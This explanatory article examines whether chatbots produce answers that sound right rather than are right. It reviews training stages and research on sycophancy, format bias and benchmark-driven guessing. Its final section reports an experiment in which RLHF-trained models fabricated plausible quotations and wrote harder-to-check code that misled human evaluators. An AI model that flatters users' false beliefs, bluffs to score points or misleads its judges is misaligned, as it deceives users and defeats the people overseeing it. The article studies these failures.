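# Do chatbots write what a good answer looks like rather than what is correct?

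## What the claim says, and how a chatbot learns to answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models, mathematical systems that estimate which word is likely to come next in a text. Since ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, critics have argued that chatbots' fluent, orderly prose is misleading because they write text that looks like a good answer, whether or not it is correct.

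The best-known wording of the complaint comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT until 2007. In 2023 Glenn Zorpette interviewed him for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* under the headline "Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already". Brooks told him that language models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", and he distinguished this from giving the right answer. Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*, published on the news site Futurism, repeated the remark. It also quoted Brooks's reason for doubting that such a system will become generally intelligent: it has no underlying model of the world, only correlations within language.

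Zorpette had asked whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would lead to machines of that kind, and part of Brooks's reply was about how people judge AI systems. Eponymous Pickle's *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023) quotes the argument at length. If someone looks at a photograph and says that it shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume they also know whether a Frisbee is edible and roughly how far one flies. Inferring broader competence from one performance is usually safe with people, but Brooks holds that it fails for AI systems.

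In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, a March 2023 blog post, Brooks also describes asking ChatGPT how to make an old piece of software run on a Mac with Apple's M1 chip. He got several well-written paragraphs that mentioned the M1 Macintosh at the start and then accurately explained the previous generation's method, which had just stopped working. Brooks (2026) tells it differently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, saying that ChatGPT recommended library calls that did not exist, though their names fitted Apple's conventions perfectly. The two accounts differ on what the error was, but in both the reply looked no different from a correct one.

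The complaint makes sense only if an answer can look good without being correct. Suppose someone asks whether eggs can be frozen in their shells. A correct answer might say in one line that they can't, because the egg swells as it freezes and cracks the shell, so it should be beaten first. A wrong but more polished answer might praise the question, put a bold heading over three bullet points, confidently claim that the shell will protect the egg for a year, and end with a reference to a food-safety agency.

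Here, form means the features of an answer that can change while its factual claims stay the same: length, layout, tone, confidence, and the presence of citations. Content means what the answer asserts and whether it addresses the question. An editor could put the right advice about eggs under a bold heading and cut the wrong advice to one flat line without making either more or less true. Whether an answer includes a citation is a matter of form, but whether the cited source exists is a matter of content. Brooks notes that made-up precedents have turned up in lawyers' briefs and judges' opinions. They had the form of legal citations, but the cases did not exist.

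### Three versions of the claim

People who repeat Brooks's remark mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one reading often does nothing for another.

The strong version of the claim is that chatbots produce only the form of an answer, and correctness is incidental. Brooks came close to this in 2026, when he wrote that the mechanism underneath a language model supplies "something that sounds like an answer" rather than answering questions directly. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* connects his view with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who observed in *On Bullshit* that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, need not think he knows the truth. According to Newsweek, Brooks regards language models as masterful bullshitters in this sense.

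Confident errors cannot establish the strong version of the claim, because any fallible speaker makes them. Better evidence would be accuracy that depends on how familiar a question looks. For example, a chatbot might solve a well-known puzzle, then give the same answer after someone changes a single fact that makes it wrong. Consistent success on problems whose solutions appear nowhere in the training text would count heavily against the strong version, since answers that merely sounded right would be correct only by luck.

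The middle version of the claim is that chatbots are often correct, but training rewards form more than it contributes to quality, so form sometimes prevails when it conflicts with accuracy. To support this, researchers need to show that the people or programs judging answers prefer the better-presented one even when it is no better overall, and that a chatbot trained on their judgments shifts in the same direction. The cleanest way to test the first point is with a rewritten pair, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature of form. The middle version would be hard to defend if judges showed no preference for form between answers of equal quality, or if they did but training on their judgments did not pass it on to the chatbot.

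The weak version is that chatbots have recognisable default shapes of answer, whether or not the answers are accurate. Counting headings, bullet points and stock openings is enough to test it, and it would be false if chatbot answers varied in shape from question to question as much as human ones do. It could be true even of a chatbot that never erred, just as an accurate encyclopedia can have a house style. Many everyday complaints about bulleted lists support the weak version but are not evidence for or against the other two.

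### Where a chatbot could pick up form

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage offers a different lesson in what an answer looks like.

Training begins with next-word prediction on an enormous body of text. According to Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, a user who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the public stock of human writing, and a good reply is "Neil Armstrong". The same kind of question about what Frodo Baggins did after the ring was destroyed yields "the Shire". Word prediction does not distinguish the first reply, a fact about the Moon, from the second, a fact about a novel.

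The same paper contains a reply to the strong version of the claim, which this resembles. Shanahan argues that the most likely continuation of a reasoning problem is an attempt to solve it, because a human response would take that form. Published text includes many problems with correct solutions, so the most likely continuation will sometimes be correct. At this stage, the model learns form and content together from the same sentences, with no separate label showing which are true. It gets the content right to the extent that the text does and that the model has learned the pattern. Readers took Shanahan to be saying that a chatbot is *just* a next-word predictor, but he rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He had been asking when the word "belief" fits, and he thinks it fits better as developers add sight, web retrieval and the ability to run code.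 Knowing that a system is trained to predict text is not enough to tell how accurate it can become by getting good at prediction.

A model that has only been through this stage hardly answers questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, replies in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms. Both outputs contain the right name, but they differ mostly in form, and arguably also in relevance, which is part of content.

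The change starts with instruction fine-tuning. Developers assemble carefully written questions with model answers and continue next-word training on those alone, so that the model learns to imitate them. This stage teaches most directly what an answer should sound like. Some researchers concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge from the first stage of training and that later training merely selects a format, a view known as the "superficial alignment hypothesis". Lambert rejects this, pointing out that base models trained by reinforcement on some mathematics problems then score higher across a range of reasoning tests.

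Preference data comes next. It consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid labeller, an ordinary user, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that compares the answers in a person's place. Some early projects let labellers mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a choice of A or B. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer is often not correct. It is only better than the other answer, perhaps because it is clearer, safer or less wrong, and both may be false.

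From these pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, in which rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.37, or about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers leaves the prediction unchanged, and no particular score means "true". If labellers kept choosing answers like the polished one about eggs, the reward model would score such answers highly, and nothing in the formula would correct the scores for factual errors.

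In the last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning works word by word towards a given text, whereas RLHF works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. Shanahan describes the effect as a small change to the question a user is really asking: which of the likely continuations would users and raters "most approve of"? People can favour answers because they are correct, and he lists better factual accuracy among the possible benefits of such tuning. The middle version of the claim casts doubt on whether approval matches correctness closely enough, given that form is so much quicker to judge than fact.

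Newer training adds a reward that does not depend on approval. In mathematics, a program can compare the final result with the known solution, and in software, it can run the code against tests. A wrong answer then earns no reward, however well it is presented. Lambert and colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in the autumn of 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made it famous soon afterwards. R1's reinforcement stage took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million hours used in the first stage. Developers have since spent far more on such training.

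Where the method applies, it is hard to call correctness incidental, because the model is rewarded for correct answers. Brooks, whose bad experience was with code, granted in 2026 that coding assistants had made "real progress" in a narrow field. But there is no such checker for advice about a lease or a quarrel, and even in mathematics, a check on the final number doesn't score the explanation around it.

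### Sycophancy and formatting habits

Two familiar complaints about chatbots may be examples of the same fault. One is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Suppose the person with the eggs had written that she always freezes them in the shell and is sure it works well. A chatbot is being sycophantic if it tells her to carry on but warns against the practice when the question is neutral.

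A chatbot's formatting habits are the ways it usually lays out an answer, such as with lists, bold text, headings, emojis or great length. Lambert prints two replies that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model gave when asked what RLHF is, one from before preference training and one from after. They contain similar information, but the earlier reply is four paragraphs of prose, while the later one is longer and has five numbered points with bold labels, followed by separate lists of applications and challenges.

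Sycophancy means telling a particular user what they want to hear, whereas formatting habits follow what a good answer usually looks like to anyone. Experimenters can therefore detect sycophancy by changing the opinion a user expresses while keeping the question fixed, which should have little effect on formatting. Sycophancy is also more serious, because it affects the content of an answer and is a fault by definition. A list doesn't make an answer less accurate by itself, and it is evidence for the middle version only if judges show format bias, a preference for lists, bold text, emojis, links or length beyond what they add to the answer.

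Flattery and heavy use of headings have the same suspected source, since labellers express a liking for agreement or for headings through the same choice between two answers. The remedies may still differ. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. Someone who didn't write the prompt has no opinion in it for the chatbot to flatter, but may like headings as much as anyone.

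### Accuracy and usefulness

An answer can be accurate but of little use, or useful but not quite accurate, and its form directly affects its usefulness. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warm reply calls the panic normal and suggests doing one run-through, choosing one or two main points, and resting. Much of the advice is the same, but a frightened person may well act only on the warm version, in which case the tone has made the advice more useful. Lambert therefore argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, and that critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style" underrate it. However, his example doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the warm reply also contains a suggestion that the blunt one lacks, a constant problem in comparisons of chatbot answers.

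An answer can also be useful when it contains many errors. Brooks recalls Greg Brockman of OpenAI explaining in 2021 that he regularly asked an early GPT model which software libraries to use. The suggestions could be wrong as long as they were close enough to get him started. Brooks agreed, provided a smart person is there to catch the mistakes. The way an answer is written can make those mistakes harder to catch. Brooks's post quotes OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-4, in which the company warned that the model's errors were often more believable than those of its predecessors, partly because of an "authoritative tone", and that users might rely on it too much as a result.

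## Theoretical arguments that training favours form, and the replies

A reward can value accuracy above form and still teach a chatbot mostly form. Suppose that a reward model's score for an answer follows a simple formula, in which accuracy and form each run from 0 to 1:

reward = a × accuracy + b × form

Suppose a is 3 and b is 1, so accuracy counts three times as much as form. Before training, the chatbot's answers average 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for form, for a reward of 2.2. One round of training could raise form by 0.10, because a tidy layout or a confident tone is easy to learn and suits almost any question. The same round could raise accuracy by only 0.02, because each new fact helps with only a few questions. Improving form therefore adds 0.10 to the reward, while improving accuracy adds 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. If training takes the larger gain each time, five rounds raise form to 0.9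 and the reward to 2.7, while accuracy stays at 0.6.

Real training changes both at once, but it moves furthest in the direction that raises the reward most. It favours form first whenever b times the available gain in form exceeds a times the available gain in accuracy. With these numbers, accuracy would have to count more than five times as much as form for training to favour accuracy first. Once form reaches its ceiling, only accuracy is left to improve, so the argument predicts that answers become polished early and then slowly become more correct.

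Form displaces accuracy only if the judge also misses errors, so nothing in the example so far has made the chatbot less accurate. Suppose the judge still gives accuracy three times the weight of form, and is choosing between a plain correct answer (accuracy 1, form 0.2) and a polished wrong one (accuracy 0, form 1). A judge who catches every error scores them 3.2 and 1. A judge who notices only one error in five gives the wrong answer full marks for accuracy four times out of five. The wrong answer then averages 2.4 for accuracy and 3.4 in total, which beats the correct answer's 3.2.

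Some evidence suggests that developers can raise accuracy in the later stages of training. Owain Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum at the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, said that after RLHF aimed at truthfulness, those models were more truthful than their base versions. He called his remarks "quick takes" and reported no new experiments.

### Agreement with a false belief

The formula does not explain why a trait other than accuracy should carry any weight in the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains this for sycophancy, which it defines as the probability that a model endorses a user's view when that view is false. It traces the growth of sycophancy to the people who compare answers.

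Their analysis idealises training in three ways. Labellers supply unlimited comparisons, the reward model can learn any pattern of scores, and training finds the best possible trade-off between high reward and staying close to the starting model. Under these assumptions, the trained model's chance of giving an answer is proportional to

(starting model's chance of giving it) × exp(β × reward)

where β is the optimisation pressure, or how hard training pushes towards high scores. Training of this kind only changes how often the model gives answers that it could already produce.

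Suppose every reply that agrees with a mistaken user scores 1, and every correction scores 0.5. The formula then gives the following rates of agreement for two starting models.

| Pressure (β) | Starting model agrees 30% of the time | Starting model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 76% | 6.9% |

In general, the change in agreement equals the starting share of agreeing answers, times the share of corrections, times the average of exp(β × reward) for agreeing answers minus the same average for corrections, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore doesn't amplify agreement if the average of exp(β × reward) is at least as high for corrections. It has little effect if the starting model is already almost certain of the truth, because the share of agreeing answers is then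 close to zero. A higher average reward for corrections is enough to prevent amplification when the pressure (β) is weak, but may not be when it is strong, because the exponential then magnifies extreme rewards and a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the rest.

The half-point advantage for agreement can come only from labellers' choices between an agreeing answer and a correction. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that labellers prefer the agreeing answer to the chance that they prefer the correction. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labellers' choices, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the average log-odds is above zero.

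Labellers can prefer agreement in most comparisons while the reward model still favours correction overall. Suppose they compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. Against nine of them, they prefer agreement by 60 to 40, which gives log-odds of 0.41 each time. The tenth correction is so clear that 99 labellers in 100 choose it, which gives −4.60. The average is about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction. If Bradley-Terry fits the choices badly, the result holds only when the labellers' bias exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit.

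Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The second possibility is relevant to Schulman's question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people judge replies to their own prompts, because people are likely to hold the beliefs their prompts express.

The theorems show what follows from a bias but don't establish that one exists, so the same researchers tested publicly available reward models for it. They took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and had the reward models score them. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several new replies to those prompts and kept the highest-scoring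 one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies generated. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

That is decent support for the middle version of the claim, but the effect is limited, because the reward favoured the truth on most prompts. Even so, a model that had been through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts than its predecessor. The formula allows for this because the overall change depends on the size of the shifts as well as on how many prompts move each way. A deployed system may still differ from the idealised result, because real reward models learn from limited data and chatbots can learn to exploit flaws in their scores.

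The analysis also yields a remedy: subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 returns agreement to its starting rate at any pressure. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all corrections that stop agreement from rising, theirs changes the trained model least. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false and needs a program to detect agreement with them. A chatbot trained to score well may also learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the program misses.

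### Rewarded guessing

Confident errors can arise even when graders reward only correctness. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

The paper, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, first explains why next-word training produces such errors. No pattern connects a birthday to the rest of a person's life, so a model that hasn't seen the date can't infer it. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This is because a model that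 generated only valid statements could also tell valid statements from invalid ones, so a model that can't tell them apart must generate some errors. Its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements.

The bound applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no factual errors but would be useless as an imitation of human writing. Later training could in principle teach a chatbot to admit ignorance only when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this.

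Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100, and one answers "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70. If the second model guesses and gets six of them right, it scores 76 but makes 24 false statements. Guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. Vague answers also earn nothing, even when they are true. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true answer about Kalai's birthday, but only an exact date can earn the point.

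Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may rank admitting ignorance below a fair answer with some invented details. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds right, which further rewards bluffing.

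The proposed solution is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model with confidence c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, but a 20 per cent guess now loses 2.2. At a threshold of 50 per cent, with a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the earlier example would fall from 76 points to 52, well behind its more cautious rival. School examiners have long done something similar. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers.

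The right threshold depends on the purpose. A low one would have suited Brockman when he was searching for software libraries, but a patient asking about a dose needs a high one. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the question to state the threshold. A model can then follow one policy for all thresholds, and a grader can check whether the model abstains when it should.

A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that next-word training offers no obvious guess to penalise, because it scores the probability that a model gives to the real next word and doesn't ask for a single guess. The reader thought that penalties for wrong guesses belonged in later training, and that the big companies were probably already using them to some extent. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes work of this kind, which trains models to reason about their uncertainty. Web search doesn't remove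 the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong grading a model that searches and finds nothing still does better to guess than to leave the question unanswered.

This argument explains how a chatbot can come to answer as if it knows something when it doesn't, without assuming any preference for form. When a reliable grader marks answers right or wrong, tone and layout earn no points, and a confident guess earns one only if it is correct. The argument therefore supports the middle version only if reward models also favour confidence for its own sake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that premise, arguing that if a reward favours length and confidence over accuracy, the trained model will shift towards detailed fabrication. The conclusion follows, but only an experiment can show how far real rewards favour length and confidence in this way. OpenAI's measurements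 of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, offer suggestive evidence. The model's confidence closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched it less closely afterwards.

### Indifference to truth

Another reader of Astral Codex Ten remembered that undergraduates in the early 2000s called it "bullshitting" when they couldn't answer an essay question and filled the page with guesses, generalities and related facts arranged like a real answer. Many professors gave such essays a pass.

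Frankfurt's use of "bullshit", which Newsweek linked to Brooks, is stricter. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints, Frankfurt says that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. The bullshitter appears to be telling us how things are but has some other purpose, and what he says may happen to be true.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this idea to chatbots. They argue that chatbots that make false statements are bullshitting, rather than lying or hallucinating, because developers designed them "to produce text that looks truth-apt without any actual concern for truth". Text is truth-apt if it can be true or false, so the phrase comes very close to Brooks's remark about what an answer should sound like. They also worry about policy, since the metaphors used for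 a new technology affect how the public and lawmakers understand it.

Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, explains the difference between two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is anything that someone produces without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise, which is closer to Frankfurt's own account in at least some passages.

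According to a summary by Ethical Psychology (2025), a blog on ethics and health care, a recent philosophical paper accepts that chatbot output may resemble bullshit but denies that the chatbot is a bullshitter, because it lacks the intentions and aims of Frankfurt's bullshitter. This objection is a serious problem for the charge of hard bullshit, but not for the charge of soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth.

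But calling a chatbot's output soft bullshit doesn't tell a reader whether it is accurate. If a chatbot has no concern for truth, then everything it writes is soft bullshit, whether it invents a court case or correctly names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon.

Training could also make a chatbot's answers depend on the truth even if the chatbot has no concern for it. A thermometer has no concern for the temperature, but its reading depends on the temperature because someone built it that way. So even if Hicks and his co-authors are right about what a chatbot lacks, it does not follow that correctness is incidental to its answers, which is the strong version of the claim. Whether correctness is incidental depends on what the training rewards and on how well anyone checks the answers.

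### Why good predictions need facts

The first reply to the strong version is that predicting text well can require knowing facts. Someone who can reliably complete Shanahan's sentence about the first person on the Moon has learned who that person was, even if their only aim was to complete the sentence. Form only narrows the answer to a person's name, and billions of names would fit.

Evans thinks a critic would be wrong to say that the model is copying whichever author it happened to read. On his account, a chatbot that answers immediately draws on many human answers at once and gives more weight to those that resemble sources which proved truthful in later training. Combining many people's forecasts often beats most of the individual forecasters, and he suggests that chatbots may benefit in a loosely similar way. He concedes that a chatbot that answers without working through the problem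 probably hasn't weighed the evidence, and that its answer will be poor if nearly all the human answers on the subject are poor. He adds that people are often in the same position, since many can state Fermat's Last Theorem but few have been through the proof.

Working through a problem can change the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and got 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted 1. All of these replies have the same form, a single number, but R1 got its number through a procedure that depends on the letters in the word.

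### Answers that a program checks

The best evidence against the strong version comes from tasks where polish can't help. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a piece of software has a certain property, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits language models well because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The checker will reject an invalid proof, and the model will have to try again.

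Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such work on 123 open-source software libraries, carried out with a company called Theorem. Programmers usually test libraries like these by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and waiting for a crash, which can reveal faults but can't rule them out. Claude instead wrote proofs, which a checker called Rocq verified. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. The proofs establish that each program would finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes.

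It is very hard to explain this as text that merely looks like a proof. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, so it can't have copied those findings from anything written about the libraries. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a longer project. Mathematicians had known a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, but Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked one, largely on its own, in 11 days. It has 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate results.

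A finished proof that passes the checker is evidence that the model can find correct steps and use error messages to find better ones, so correctness isn't incidental to the process. A defender of the strong version might object that the checker is wholly responsible, because it rejects plausible but wrong attempts until a correct one turns up. But if a text generator had a nine in ten chance of getting each line right, a hundred-line proof would come out correct only about once in 38,000 attempts. The checker does help a great deal by showing where an attempt fails, so that the model can repair it. For that reason, we can't infer from a finished proof how often the model's first answer was right.

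A checked proof still guarantees only the statement it proves. Someone could prove that a sorting program always returns a list as long as its input, even if the program doesn't sort at all. In *The proof is in the spec*, the verification specialists Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the software. In the Anthropic project, the guarantee holds for a simplified model of one kind of processor and of the Linux operating system. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

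In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the exact properties they have verified. Readers used to assume that such software had passed a demanding test, because the work took experts years and their reputations depended on it. AI has made the proofs much easier to produce, so the phrase no longer gives that assurance. It has become something like a citation, which adds authority to a claim but is only as good as what it refers to.

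Other kinds of error in software have no general checker. A logic bug breaks the unwritten rules for how a program should work, for example by letting one customer see another's orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs don't crash the program and that automated tools rarely detect them. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify precisely, and a program's user interface to the car's seat, where much depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. Good advice is usually hard to specify for the same reason, because it depends on who is asking.

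The proofs therefore hardly affect the middle version. A model can be rewarded for code that is correct and for advice that pleases a judge, and its success at code doesn't show how it behaves when giving advice. Having a known answer to a question also helps little unless someone uses it in training. Shapira and colleagues found reward models favouring the user's mistake on questions whose answers anyone could have looked up.

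## Experiments that train models on approval

If form is easier to improve than accuracy, training a chatbot on approval should change its form first, and length is one of the easiest features to change. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained a reward model on each of three sets of preference data, then used each reward model to train a small chatbot built on Meta's Llama. In the first set, WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. The second, Stack, contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the preferred answer is the one with more votes. For the third, RLCD, researchers instructed a language model to write better and worse replies, so no human judged them.

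The answers grew longer in all three cases. On WebGPT they more than doubled, from an average of 100 tokens to 230 (a token is a word or part of one). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. Suppose 100-token answers earn a reward of 0 and 200-token answers earn 1, both before and after training. A chatbot that switches from 100 tokens to 200 gains a full point, although its answers are no better for their length. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that, or 2 per cent, remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

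This method probably overstates the role of length. If training teaches a chatbot to add a useful fact, the answer moves into a longer band, and the calculation credits the gain to length. A second experiment gets round the problem by removing the reward model and rewarding length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and an answer half that length scores 0.5, regardless of content. A panel of LLM judges then compared each trained chatbot's answers with the original chatbot's. The table also shows the results of skipping the training and keeping the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot.

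| Preference data | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after length-only training | Win rate for longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues warn that the LLM judges may favour length, which would inflate the results of both kinds of training. But the judges can't have been just counting words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the length-trained chatbot's answers averaged 118 tokens and won more often than they lost. The training also penalised the chatbot for straying far from the original model. The researchers suspect this explains the result, because the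 penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the chatbot had to lengthen its answers by describing more. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT win rate fell to 53 per cent.

So rewarding only form may have improved the content a little. But the reward models seem to have learned little besides length. The WebGPT reward model picked the answer that people preferred 61.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers balanced its training data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, that fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance. Nobody checked the facts in the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell.

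### A few hundred biased pairs

A preference for form can be rare in the data and still have a large effect. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took about 71,600 pairs from a public dataset and removed those with lists or bold text. They trained a reward model on the rest and tested it on pairs rewritten to differ only in whether they had a list, or only in whether they had bold text. The model scored the version with a list higher 51 per cent of the time and the version with bold text higher 57.5 per cent of the time.

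The researchers then added rewritten pairs in which the formatted version always won. When these amounted to 0.7 per cent of the original data, or at most 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5 per cent and the preference for bold text to 88 per cent. Even 0.14 per cent, or at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists to 71.5 per cent. The researchers had already removed any pair in which an answer with a list lost, which favoured the bias. In ordinary data, where such answers sometimes lose, 100 pairs would probably matter less.

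Zhang and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn the bias by using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This common alternative to RLHF trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. A version of Llama 3 wrote five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained Llama on the best and worst of each five. Llama already used lists and bold text heavily, and it used them more after training with any of the reward models, even the one trained without formatted answers. Cleaning the reward model's data was therefore not enough to prevent the increase. The researchers attributed this to format being easier to change than quality, as the theory would suggest.

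This experiment supports the middle version of the claim, with good evidence that training passes a judge's preference for form on to the chatbot. But Zhang and colleagues planted the bias themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real judges favour lists. It also doesn't test whether the additional lists made the answers less accurate.

### Do chatbots learn to mislead their judges?

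Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a chatbot built on Llama 2 answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

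The researchers trained one version of the reading chatbot with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In programming, they rewarded the chatbot if its program passed the two easiest available tests, to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

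| Task and source of reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was unearned. The last two columns count only questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its answers to the same questions became harder to judge. Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

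On the reading questions, the chatbot invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the invented evidence was plausible. The chatbot once defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The chatbot's programs also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

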